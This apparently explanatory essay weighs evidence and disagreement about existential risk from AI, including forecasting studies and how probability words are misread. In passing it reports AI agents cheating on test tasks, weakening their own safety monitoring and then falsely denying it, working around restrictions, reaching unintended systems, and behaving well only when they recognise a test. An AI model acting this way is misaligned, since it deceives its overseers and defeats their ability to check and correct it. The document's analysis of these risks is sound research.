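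Both findings may be right, since they concern different companies. A company can hand over most of its programming to AI without speeding up much if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Google's finding may also be out of date. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Either AI's contribution grew in those six weeks or the two statements use different standards for what counts as significant. The October report is therefore weaker evidence for scepticism than it was.

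### Whether solving problems leads to self-improvement

The most impressive evidence seems to come from AI's results in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and in October it released hundreds of other results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) argues that such results don't show that AI can sustain its own improvement. Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on black holes, thinks the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts. He thinks a famous open problem suits AI because people have already formulated the question and developed most of the tools.

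Klainerman grants that some systems improve parts of themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own software and tests the changes, some of which make it better at making further changes. But people chose its objective and its tests. He asks what objective anyone could have set a machine to make it discover calculus or quantum mechanics. He also compares self-improving AI to attempts to create life from simple chemicals. After seventy years, chemists can make many of the components but still can't get them to sustain one another.

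The question about calculus is a good one, but it has a possible answer. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced the people who discovered calculus. A simple objective can lead to new concepts, at least given enough time, and Klainerman would need to explain why training can't do something similar. The comparison with life is weaker. A half-finished cell does nothing, but a half-automated laboratory still produces better AI, so a company can remove people from the process gradually.

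He and METR don't contradict each other. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". Klainerman is asking for a process that needs no people, and METR measured people who work faster with AI. If superintelligence is dangerous, it would be dangerous whether or not people supplied some of the ideas. Klainerman's argument is therefore mainly a reason to expect superintelligence later, and it does little to show that it would be safe. (He also objects to building machines meant to surpass people in every intellectual capacity.)

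In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capability determines how quickly AI spreads. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes can kill people. An AI system can do enormous harm only if it has power over important things, and they think people will hand over that power slowly, after seeing how the system performs where less is at stake. In the meantime, people can use audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system may access.

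On this view, a graph of time horizons is weak evidence about danger, and better evidence is how much authority people give to AI. By early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and people had taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). This rapid adoption doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because asking a chatbot for a recipe gives it far less authority than letting it run a power grid.

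Two other developments are harder for them to explain. AI companies can use AI in their own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt it, and that research is where METR found the acceleration. In several incidents in 2026, agents also reached systems that nobody had meant to give them access to, and slow adoption protects people only if AI systems stay within the systems where people deploy them.

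### Misbehaviour in tests

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes data on how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The worst model cheated almost eighty times as often as the best, and two of the strongest models available had the lowest rates, so an optimist can argue that cheating isn't an unavoidable result of training a capable agent. If misbehaviour fell as capability rose, that would be evidence against the argument for loss of control, which implies that the problem should get harder.

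A worried reader will notice that even the best model cheats, and that a rate of 0.8% would mean 8,000 cases in a million runs. The reader may also suspect that a low rate could reflect a more capable model hiding its cheating better, rather than cheating less. Developers also know that testers look for this behaviour, so they have good reason to train it away in situations that resemble the tests.

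The rates at which AI agents cheat modestly support the premise that AI systems pursue goals their makers didn't intend, because no developer wants an agent that fakes its work. But cheating is far from an attempt to take power, so the rates provide almost no information about whether such a system would try to disempower anyone.

### Incidents in real use

Real incidents avoid one weakness of tests, where the tester invents the situation. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Later that month, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites,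 mostly by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Worried readers see an agent weakening its own monitoring as something they have predicted for years. It resembles the example in the standard argument, in which a system resists correction because correction would stop it from reaching its goal. Sceptics think the software tried too hard to finish a job. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, though it admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Sceptics also point out that nobody died, that the companies found the problems, and that engineers can fix them.

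Over-persistence seems the more likely explanation for most of the cases, but this is only partly reassuring, because the argument for loss of control does not depend on malice. A much more capable system that tried too hard to finish a job would be close to what Bostrom described in 2002. The incidents should therefore raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk somewhat, unless she already expected agents to behave like this. The size of the increase depends mostly on whether she thinks companies will fix the problem faster than capabilities grow. The claim that companies catch such actions also needs qualifying, because in one of its cases Anthropic took two months to detect and report the action.

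Readers can conclude little from the count of 19 incidents. The rate would be far higher if OpenAI's agents had run a thousand tasks than if they had run a billion, and readers don't know how many incidents went unnoticed. A company that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that does neither. People would need the number of incidents per million tasks, found by equally thorough searches, to compare companies or years.

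### Theory and analogy

Most of the case for existential risk was made before any AI system could misbehave in a significant way. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, because it could design better machines itself. Klainerman points out that people often leave out Good's condition that the machine must stay controllable.

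An argument can change a reasonable person's mind by showing that something she already believes implies something she hadn't considered. It has no likelihood ratio in the usual sense, because it isn't an observation. She should count it once, even if she hears it from ten people. The repetition shows that the argument is popular, and perhaps that ten people failed to find a flaw in it, but it doesn't make the argument ten times stronger.

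A theory also gains support when it predicts something that rival theories did not. Some agents in 2026 interfered with their monitoring, but both instrumental convergence and a much more mundane theory predict this. Instrumental convergence implies that agents will tend to avoid being interfered with, whatever their final goals. The mundane theory is that developers reward agents for finishing tasks and so get agents that push through obstacles. To tell the two apart, researchers could look for agents that protect their ability to act when doing so doesn't help with the current task. That would be surprising under the mundane theory and much less so under instrumental convergence.

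People on both sides rely on analogies. Worried people compare humanity to the other apes, whose survival now depends on what a more intelligent species decides. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and Klainerman compares self-improvement to the creation of life. An analogy is only as good as the relevant similarities between the things it compares. Humans didn't dominate other apes by intelligence alone, and the apes didn't design humans or test them first. Electricity doesn't make plans. These comparisons can suggest mechanisms to look for, such as competition for resources or slow adoption, but they are a poor source of probabilities because a person can get almost any number by choosing the analogy to fit.

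### What a reassuring result would look like

Passing a safety test may not show that a model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so that dangerous capabilities "could go undetected before deployment". A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass, but its developers will learn little about how it behaves in real use.

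An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, meaning it would act against its users given the opportunity. A safe model passes the test 80% of the time. A dangerous one passes 40% of the time if it doesn't detect that it is being tested, and always passes if it does. The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous after each result.

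| How often a dangerous model recognises the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 11% | 43% |
| Half the time | 18% | 27% |
| Always | 24% | 0% |

In the top row, a pass cuts the probability almost in half. In the middle row, a pass hardly lowers it and a failure is less alarming, because the test no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones well. The bottom row is correct, although it looks absurd, because if dangerous models always recognise the test, only safe ones ever fail it.

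This also answers Andreessen's complaint about people whom no result can reassure. Someone can reasonably find a perfect score suspicious, but they must then find a clumsy failure reassuring. In every row, the probabilities after the two results, weighted by how likely each result is, average to the original 20%, so nobody can consistently expect to become more worried whatever happens.

The problem already affects real results. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, at 0.8%, but its system card, which Mowshowitz quoted in a November review, reported more signs than before of the model recognising when it was under evaluation. The model may simply cheat less, but the 0.8% would be better evidence of that if the same rate showed up in ordinary use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users and accepted that the risk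 was low, but worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the assessment.

Better evidence would come from checking how well the tests work. Researchers can train a model to misbehave secretly, then see whether a team that hasn't been told about the fault can find it. If such teams caught nearly every planted fault, a clean result on a real model would be much stronger evidence. Investigators can also attack the safeguards themselves. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks doing this inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. If the investigators had found nothing, that would have been reassuring, because the attack could easily have exposed vulnerabilities.

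Even a perfect set of tests would cover only the models that exist. Nobody can infer from a safe model in 2026 that its successor in 2030 will be safe, or from a model that cheats that its successor will try to seize power. A trend across models would be better evidence about future ones. If several generations of increasingly capable models were each easier to correct than the last, and tests that catch planted faults confirmed it, people who expect loss of control ought to lower their estimates of its likelihood a good deal.

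### The evidence dilemma

AI may change faster than researchers can collect good evidence about it. Bengio and colleagues call the problem this creates for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. The evidence in their own report dated quickly. In February 2026 they wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By November METR was measuring time horizons of up to 27 hours. Part of the difference is that METR counts tasks a model completes only half the time, but a policymaker who relied on the February figure would still have badly underestimated what AI could do by the end of the year.

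Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that rules should rest on credible evidence about risks and what works, and that governments should help produce it. They recommend, for example, that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that the law protect outside researchers who test AI systems for flaws.

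Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is irreplaceable, but warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before and are simple to measure. A gradual loss of human control has not happened before and would not be simple to measure. They add that industries have often demanded more evidence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies did in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s.

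The history of tobacco is a good reason to question the motives of people who demand more evidence, but it doesn't settle the question for AI. By the mid-1960s there was already strong evidence that smoking kills, and the tobacco companies were disputing it. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will end humanity, and someone who asks for it may sincerely want to know. However, a government that insists on direct evidence of an extinction risk sets a standard that no true warning could meet in time, so it can reasonably ask only for evidence about the premises behind the warning.

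The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the International AI Safety Report, and Casper and his co-authors conclude that regulation should first aim to produce evidence, by making companies document and share what they know. The redactions in METR's assessment are an obvious place to start. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would not restrict any model but would let lawmakers read what the public can't.

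## Finding which future events would change minds

People who disagree about the risk from AI can respond correctly to the same evidence and still end up further apart, so they may do better to ask in advance which future events would bring them closer together. A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person believes about the main question. To look for one, a forecaster names an event that will either have happened or not by a fixed date. She then estimates how likely the event is, and how high the risk from AI would be if it happened and if it didn't. If the two risk estimates are the same, the event isn't a crux for her, even if she disagrees with other people about whether it will happen.

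### A two-month search for cruxes

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after experts and superforecasters had hardly changed each other's views in its 2022 tournament. The journal *Risk Analysis* published an article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives the article's details.

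The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended several of them. Nobody in between took part, so the size of the gap reflects who was recruited, not how opinion in general is divided.

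The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best ones into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each.

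They counted only human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" as an existential catastrophe. In such a collapse, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year (roughly a hundredth of its present size) or the population stays below one million, for at least a million years. This definition excludes a permanent dictatorship over eight billion people, as well as a world in which AI systems make every important decision and humans live comfortably but powerlessly.

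At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, which they could have learned from the news. The most worried sceptic finished at 2% and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4%, so the two groups still didn't overlap.

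Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. In a final survey, each side wrote down the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission matters because the sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

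Opponents in other fields don't always convince each other either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents in this way. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What an answer is worth

Rosenberg and colleagues measured each crux by its value of information, which is how much a person can expect her forecast to improve when she learns the answer. In one of their examples, a participant puts the risk at 25% and names an event that has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, she will lower her estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. Her average future estimate is

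20% × 6.2% + 80% × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

As with any test result, the average has to equal her present estimate, so the 29.7% follows from the other three numbers. The organisers calculated this fourth number for each participant instead of asking for it.

The spread between 6.2% and 29.7% shows how much the answer would tell her. But an event could have a wide spread and still be a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen, so the value of information also takes the event's probability into account. The calculation scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If an answer moves her from *q* to *p*, the improvement she can expect in her score is

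*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

With base-10 logarithms, the move from 25% to 6.2% is worth about 0.054 and the move from 25% to 29.7% about 0.0025. Weighting these by their probabilities, 20% and 80%, gives 0.0127. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244, so this crux is worth about 5% as much.

That is typical of the best cruxes the participants found. Each person's own most informative question was worth 5.3% of a perfect answer for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. In absolute terms, the sceptics had much less room to change their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would contradict themselves by seeing more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, since a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%.

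Some events would alarm the sceptics but made poor cruxes because the sceptics thought them so unlikely. One question described two AI-caused disasters within three years, the second of which killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $10 billion of damage. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened by 2030, but gave it only a 0.25% chance.

Other questions divided the groups sharply but weren't cruxes. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would by 2030 require AI systems to be tested before release, and the median sceptic gave 10%. But the median participant in each group would not have changed their estimate of the risk either way. The same was true of whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

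The most informative questions for each group were about whether people they already agreed with would change their minds. For the concerned group, the best question due by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the risk had halved. For the sceptics, it was whether the median estimate among superforecasters from the 2022 tournament would reach 5%. This can be reasonable rather than tribal, because when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, it suggests that they have seen good new evidence. But the median sceptic would learn nothing if the alignment researchers changed their minds, so each side evidently thinks the other side's experts are poor judges of evidence.

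### The best shared crux

The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

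The table shows the forecasts of the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom the organisers called Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at present | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that they will | 15% | 31.5% | |

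Rosenberg and colleagues combined the last row into a single probability of about 22% and concluded that learning the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 to 21.5 points. A weighted average of the two possible gaps gives 21.7. The published figure apparently comes from measuring a 5.35% reduction on the logarithmic scale and applying it to the original gap. By either calculation, the best shared crux anyone found would narrow the gap by about one point.

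Finding the dangerous abilities would widen the disagreement between Blake and Yael, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake only slightly more. Their views would move closer only if years passed without anyone finding such abilities.

Even that convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. With Yael's own probability of 31.5%, her two possible estimates average to the 22.9% she already holds, so she has no reason to expect to move towards Blake. The expected gap shrinks only because the calculation uses 22%, which makes the reassuring answer more likely than she thinks.

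Learning whether alignment researchers had halved their estimates would probably widen disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant who started at 30%, would drop to 15% if they had and rise to 33.8% if they hadn't. Claire, a sceptic whose estimate was one in a billion, wouldn't change it in either case. Since both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, Riley will probably end up further from Claire.

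### Where the 2030 questions stand in late 2026

The evaluation question appears to be unresolved, with four years to go. METR's reports from autumn 2026 cover how long a task models can complete and how much AI speeds up research, but they don't show that a model could survive and spread on its own. Some of the year's incidents come close to parts of the question, because agents got into systems nobody had meant them to reach and weakened the monitoring of their own work. But getting around a monitor is much easier than staying online while a company tries to switch the system off.

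The wording may also be ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked what a model must do to count as avoiding deactivation. Renting servers from several cloud companies, so that new copies start up whenever one is shut down, might be enough. Or the model might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which would be much harder for a frontier model that needs specialised hardware. If evaluators found only the easier ability, Blake and Yael might disagree about whether their crux had happened.

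The next table compares this question with five others. The percentages are medians of separate answers, so the figures in a row may not average to any one person's estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance in 2023, concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk if it happens / if not | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI could survive and spread on its own | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | Apparently open |
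| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem, an open Hilbert problem or the Collatz conjecture | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | Happened |
| A developer tries to disable a major AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.8% | Arguably half met |
| AI writes and deploys better AI-writing software, unasked and without permission | 10% / 2% | 30% / 20.7% | No known case |
| The US requires testing before release | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | Not met, since the federal framework is voluntary |
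| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% / 5% | 10% / 25.8% | Very far from it |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November 2026, settles the mathematics question, because the problem is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. Neither group had expected this by 2030, although the sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did. If the participants correctly predicted their own reactions in 2023, the proof should hardly affect their estimates of the risk, which makes it a poor crux despite being a surprise. The median concerned participant expected to be slightly *less* worried if it happened, and the median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12% instead of 0.10%. But the question didn't cover how early the proof might come, and someone who thinks the danger depends on how fast AI improves could reasonably raise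 her estimate because it came years before the deadline.

The shutdown question is harder to judge. Its list of power-seeking behaviours includes hacking and getting around a developer's attempts to curtail the system, and some of the 2026 incidents seem to qualify. But the question also requires the developer to then try to disable or destroy the system. Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations, which restricts its models without disabling them.

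AI now writes most of the code at leading companies, but this doesn't meet the test for AI that improves AI, because people ask for the code and decide whether to use it. A fall in investment would have reassured the concerned group more than any other event in the table, but investment has risen instead. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), says data centre construction is set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

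### Whether people know what would change their minds

The participants' answers were sometimes unstable. The concerned group answered the question about two escalating disasters twice. When they spent ten minutes on it, the median participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent an hour, the median was 17%, which is lower than the group's starting estimate. One participant's answer was 90% and another's was 6%. Perhaps the hour gave some of them time to consider that people might respond to a disaster by making AI safer.

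People may also be wrong about what would change their minds. The concerned participants mostly said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their forecasts. But three of them lowered their forecasts, one from 60% to 30%, because governments began paying attention to AI during the project. Politics may affect the concerned group's forecasts more than its answers about specific policies suggest.

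There were only 22 participants, so the ranking of most questions could easily be due to chance. The evaluation question was one of the few that stayed near the top when Rosenberg and colleagues accounted for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* contains the pseudonymous forecasts and the analysis code, so readers can test other ways of ranking the questions.

A forecaster can expect something to follow an event without thinking that the event would cause it. She might say that the risk is higher in futures where the government passes strict AI laws, because governments tend to pass such laws after something alarming happens. She can still think that the laws themselves would make people safer.

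People can disagree about whether the same event would be a sign of higher or lower risk, as they do about rapid economic growth. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%. Of all 22 participants, ten thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI this productive must be dangerously powerful, and others that people must have learned to control it. Before waiting decades to see whether an event happens, two people should at least check that they agree on whether it would suggest higher or lower risk.

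### Four disagreements about the longer run

Since events before 2030 explained so little of the gap, most of it must come from what people expect to happen later or from how they reason. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work (90% among sceptics and 88% in the concerned group), though people often assume they disagree about this.

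They disagreed about how long it would then take AI to surpass humans at everything that matters. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three sceptics said it would never happen. Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

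They also disagreed about whether an AI's goals would lead it to kill everyone. Sceptics argued that an AI could have an enormous range of goals, few of which require killing everyone. Concerned participants replied that an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of almost any ambitious goal, by using the resources people need to live. The median estimate that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% among concerned participants and 0.02% among sceptics. Their estimates for extinction through human misuse of AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%.

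The difficulty of killing every human explains some, but not most, of the gap. When the question was whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

The last of the four disagreements was about how society would respond. Sceptics expected early signs of danger to make people act, while concerned participants expected companies and countries to keep developing AI because each feared losing to the others.

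The two groups' forecasts are much closer over a longer period and a wider set of outcomes. Participants estimated the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or lead people to rate their own lives as very bad. The median estimate was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole thousand years.

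They may still disagree about extinction, since a sceptic's 30% may consist almost entirely of futures in which people survive but are miserable. Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting the year 3000, either. But the result suggests that it would be a mistake to call the sceptics complacent. They gave this wider set of outcomes a 7.6% chance by 2100, about sixty times their estimate for existential catastrophe, and several of them thought even a 1% risk was too high.

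The strict definition therefore leaves out part of what both groups fear. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading, because they thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after deciding that an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive. A person who counts permanent disempowerment as existential can't use the 0.12% or the 20% as an estimate of the risk they have in mind.

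### Slow change and the fate of less intelligent species

Rosenberg and colleagues traced some of the disagreement to beliefs that aren't about AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before believing that humanity could die out within a century. The concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents when humans spread across the world. To them, if the arrival of a more intelligent species is usually bad for the others, the surprising claim is that humans would be fine alongside much smarter AI. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim.

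The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas sceptics wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous. The evaluation question was a good crux partly because answering it would turn a theoretical argument into an observation.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed whether this is a difference in worldview. One said the concerned participants might trust long arguments only about AI, which could be special pleading for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions people are defending. A sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, but anyone who expects a break with history needs a theory of why this time is different.

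The second explanation seems right as far as it goes, but a theory can be needed and still be false. Long arguments about the future have usually been wrong, as a further reply noted, and this one failed to persuade a group chosen for good judgement. That should worry the argument's defenders, but it isn't decisive, because the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and slow change is a much safer assumption over two years than over eighty. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether the same people favour the same kinds of argument in other debates, which would help show whether the difference is general.

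### Facts, causes and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025, looked for the sources of disagreement about AI without needing the people who disagree to take part. The study used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models sorted each premise into one of five types: a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value.

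The corpus contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and found that 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. The share was only 37% for conclusions about AI's effect on jobs, because an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about work can often both be true.

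The speakers disagreed about existential risk mainly over causes and forecasts. They seldom disagreed about current facts, and values mattered little. Values and the definition of a genuine human connection mattered much more in disagreements about AI companions.

The result fits the adversarial collaboration, where both sides wanted humanity to survive and expected powerful AI but disagreed about what would follow. It also explains why a better briefing on today's AI models won't settle the dispute. Evidence can resolve disagreements about causes and forecasts, though much of it may come too late to be useful.

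The method has weaknesses. About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to infer. Speakers left values unstated more often than any other type of premise, so the finding that values matter little depends partly on the models' guesses. Two people checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers. Podcast guests are also an unusual group, and on a show that favours scientists and engineers, they will probably talk more about mechanisms than about what makes a future worth having. Someone who would welcome conscious machines as humanity's successors disagrees with Ord's defenders about values, even if few such people appear on the podcast.

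Koçak and colleagues' comparison of two guests shows how their method can help in the search for a crux. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the fears are overstated, argues that AI will develop gradually and that people will find countermeasures as they go. For example, he expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages from other AI systems much as spam filters block junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, compares such control to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that there is no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

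LeCun and Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. A natural question for them is whether developers will contain every serious failure of increasingly capable agents over the next five years. A failure that nobody could contain should trouble LeCun. Five years of successful containment would give Yampolskiy much less reason to change his mind, because he could still expect a later failure to cause extinction.

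## Giving the answer and deciding without agreement

A forecaster can define a question about AI exactly, estimate a probability, and still be misunderstood, as were some of the people who warned about extinction in September 2026. The standard research on this problem is about climate change, because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) describes uncertainty in words with official numerical meanings.

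### How people hear "unlikely"

On the IPCC's scale, "unlikely" means a probability below 33% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and estimate the intended probabilities. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". About half of these readers could consult the official scale at any time, which helped only a little. Other volunteers saw the numerical range beside the words, and their median for "very unlikely" was 17%, still above the official range but much closer to it. The share of estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%.

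Some of the confusion may have come from the sentences, since the researchers had reworded four of them and some ended up as double negatives. But *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people again took the words to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

If people hear statements about AI in the same way, a researcher who calls extinction "very unlikely" and means 2% could leave many listeners thinking the chance is one in three, which would alarm people she meant to reassure.

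The official scales also differ from each other. In US intelligence reports, "very unlikely" means 5–20%, so an intelligence analyst would call Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance of extinction "very unlikely", while the IPCC would call it "unlikely". The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. It would describe both the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI and an estimate of one in a billion, although the first is almost four million times the second.

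The simplest remedy is to put the number next to the word. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested this on 924 people using the intelligence scale. The ranges readers had in mind overlapped with the intended ranges by 32% on average when they saw words alone, and by 66% when the range followed the word in brackets. A link to a table helped much less, perhaps because few people follow such links. In an earlier study, readers opened the table about one time in eight.

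Even professionals can interpret a word differently when the stakes are high. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, possibly because some of them consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high. Someone who calls a catastrophe from AI "likely" may also mean a 10% chance, so it's worth asking what probability they mean.

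Words also suggest things other than a probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025), compared "unlikely" with phrases such as "a small possibility" in eight experiments. People took both to mean roughly 20%. But in one experiment, 48% of participants thought a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Readers thought of reasons the event would not happen when they saw "unlikely", and of reasons it would when they saw "a small possibility".

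The researchers recommend the positive phrases because "unlikely" makes climate scientists seem more divided than they are. That advice doesn't work well for AI, where experts are divided and a phrase that suggests agreement would mislead. A forecaster who wants to sound neither dismissive nor alarming can give both probabilities, such as a 5% chance that it happens and a 95% chance that it doesn't.

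### One answer for three readers

Take the forecaster who gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by the end of 2100 if somebody builds superintelligence, and an even chance that somebody will. To another researcher, she might write:

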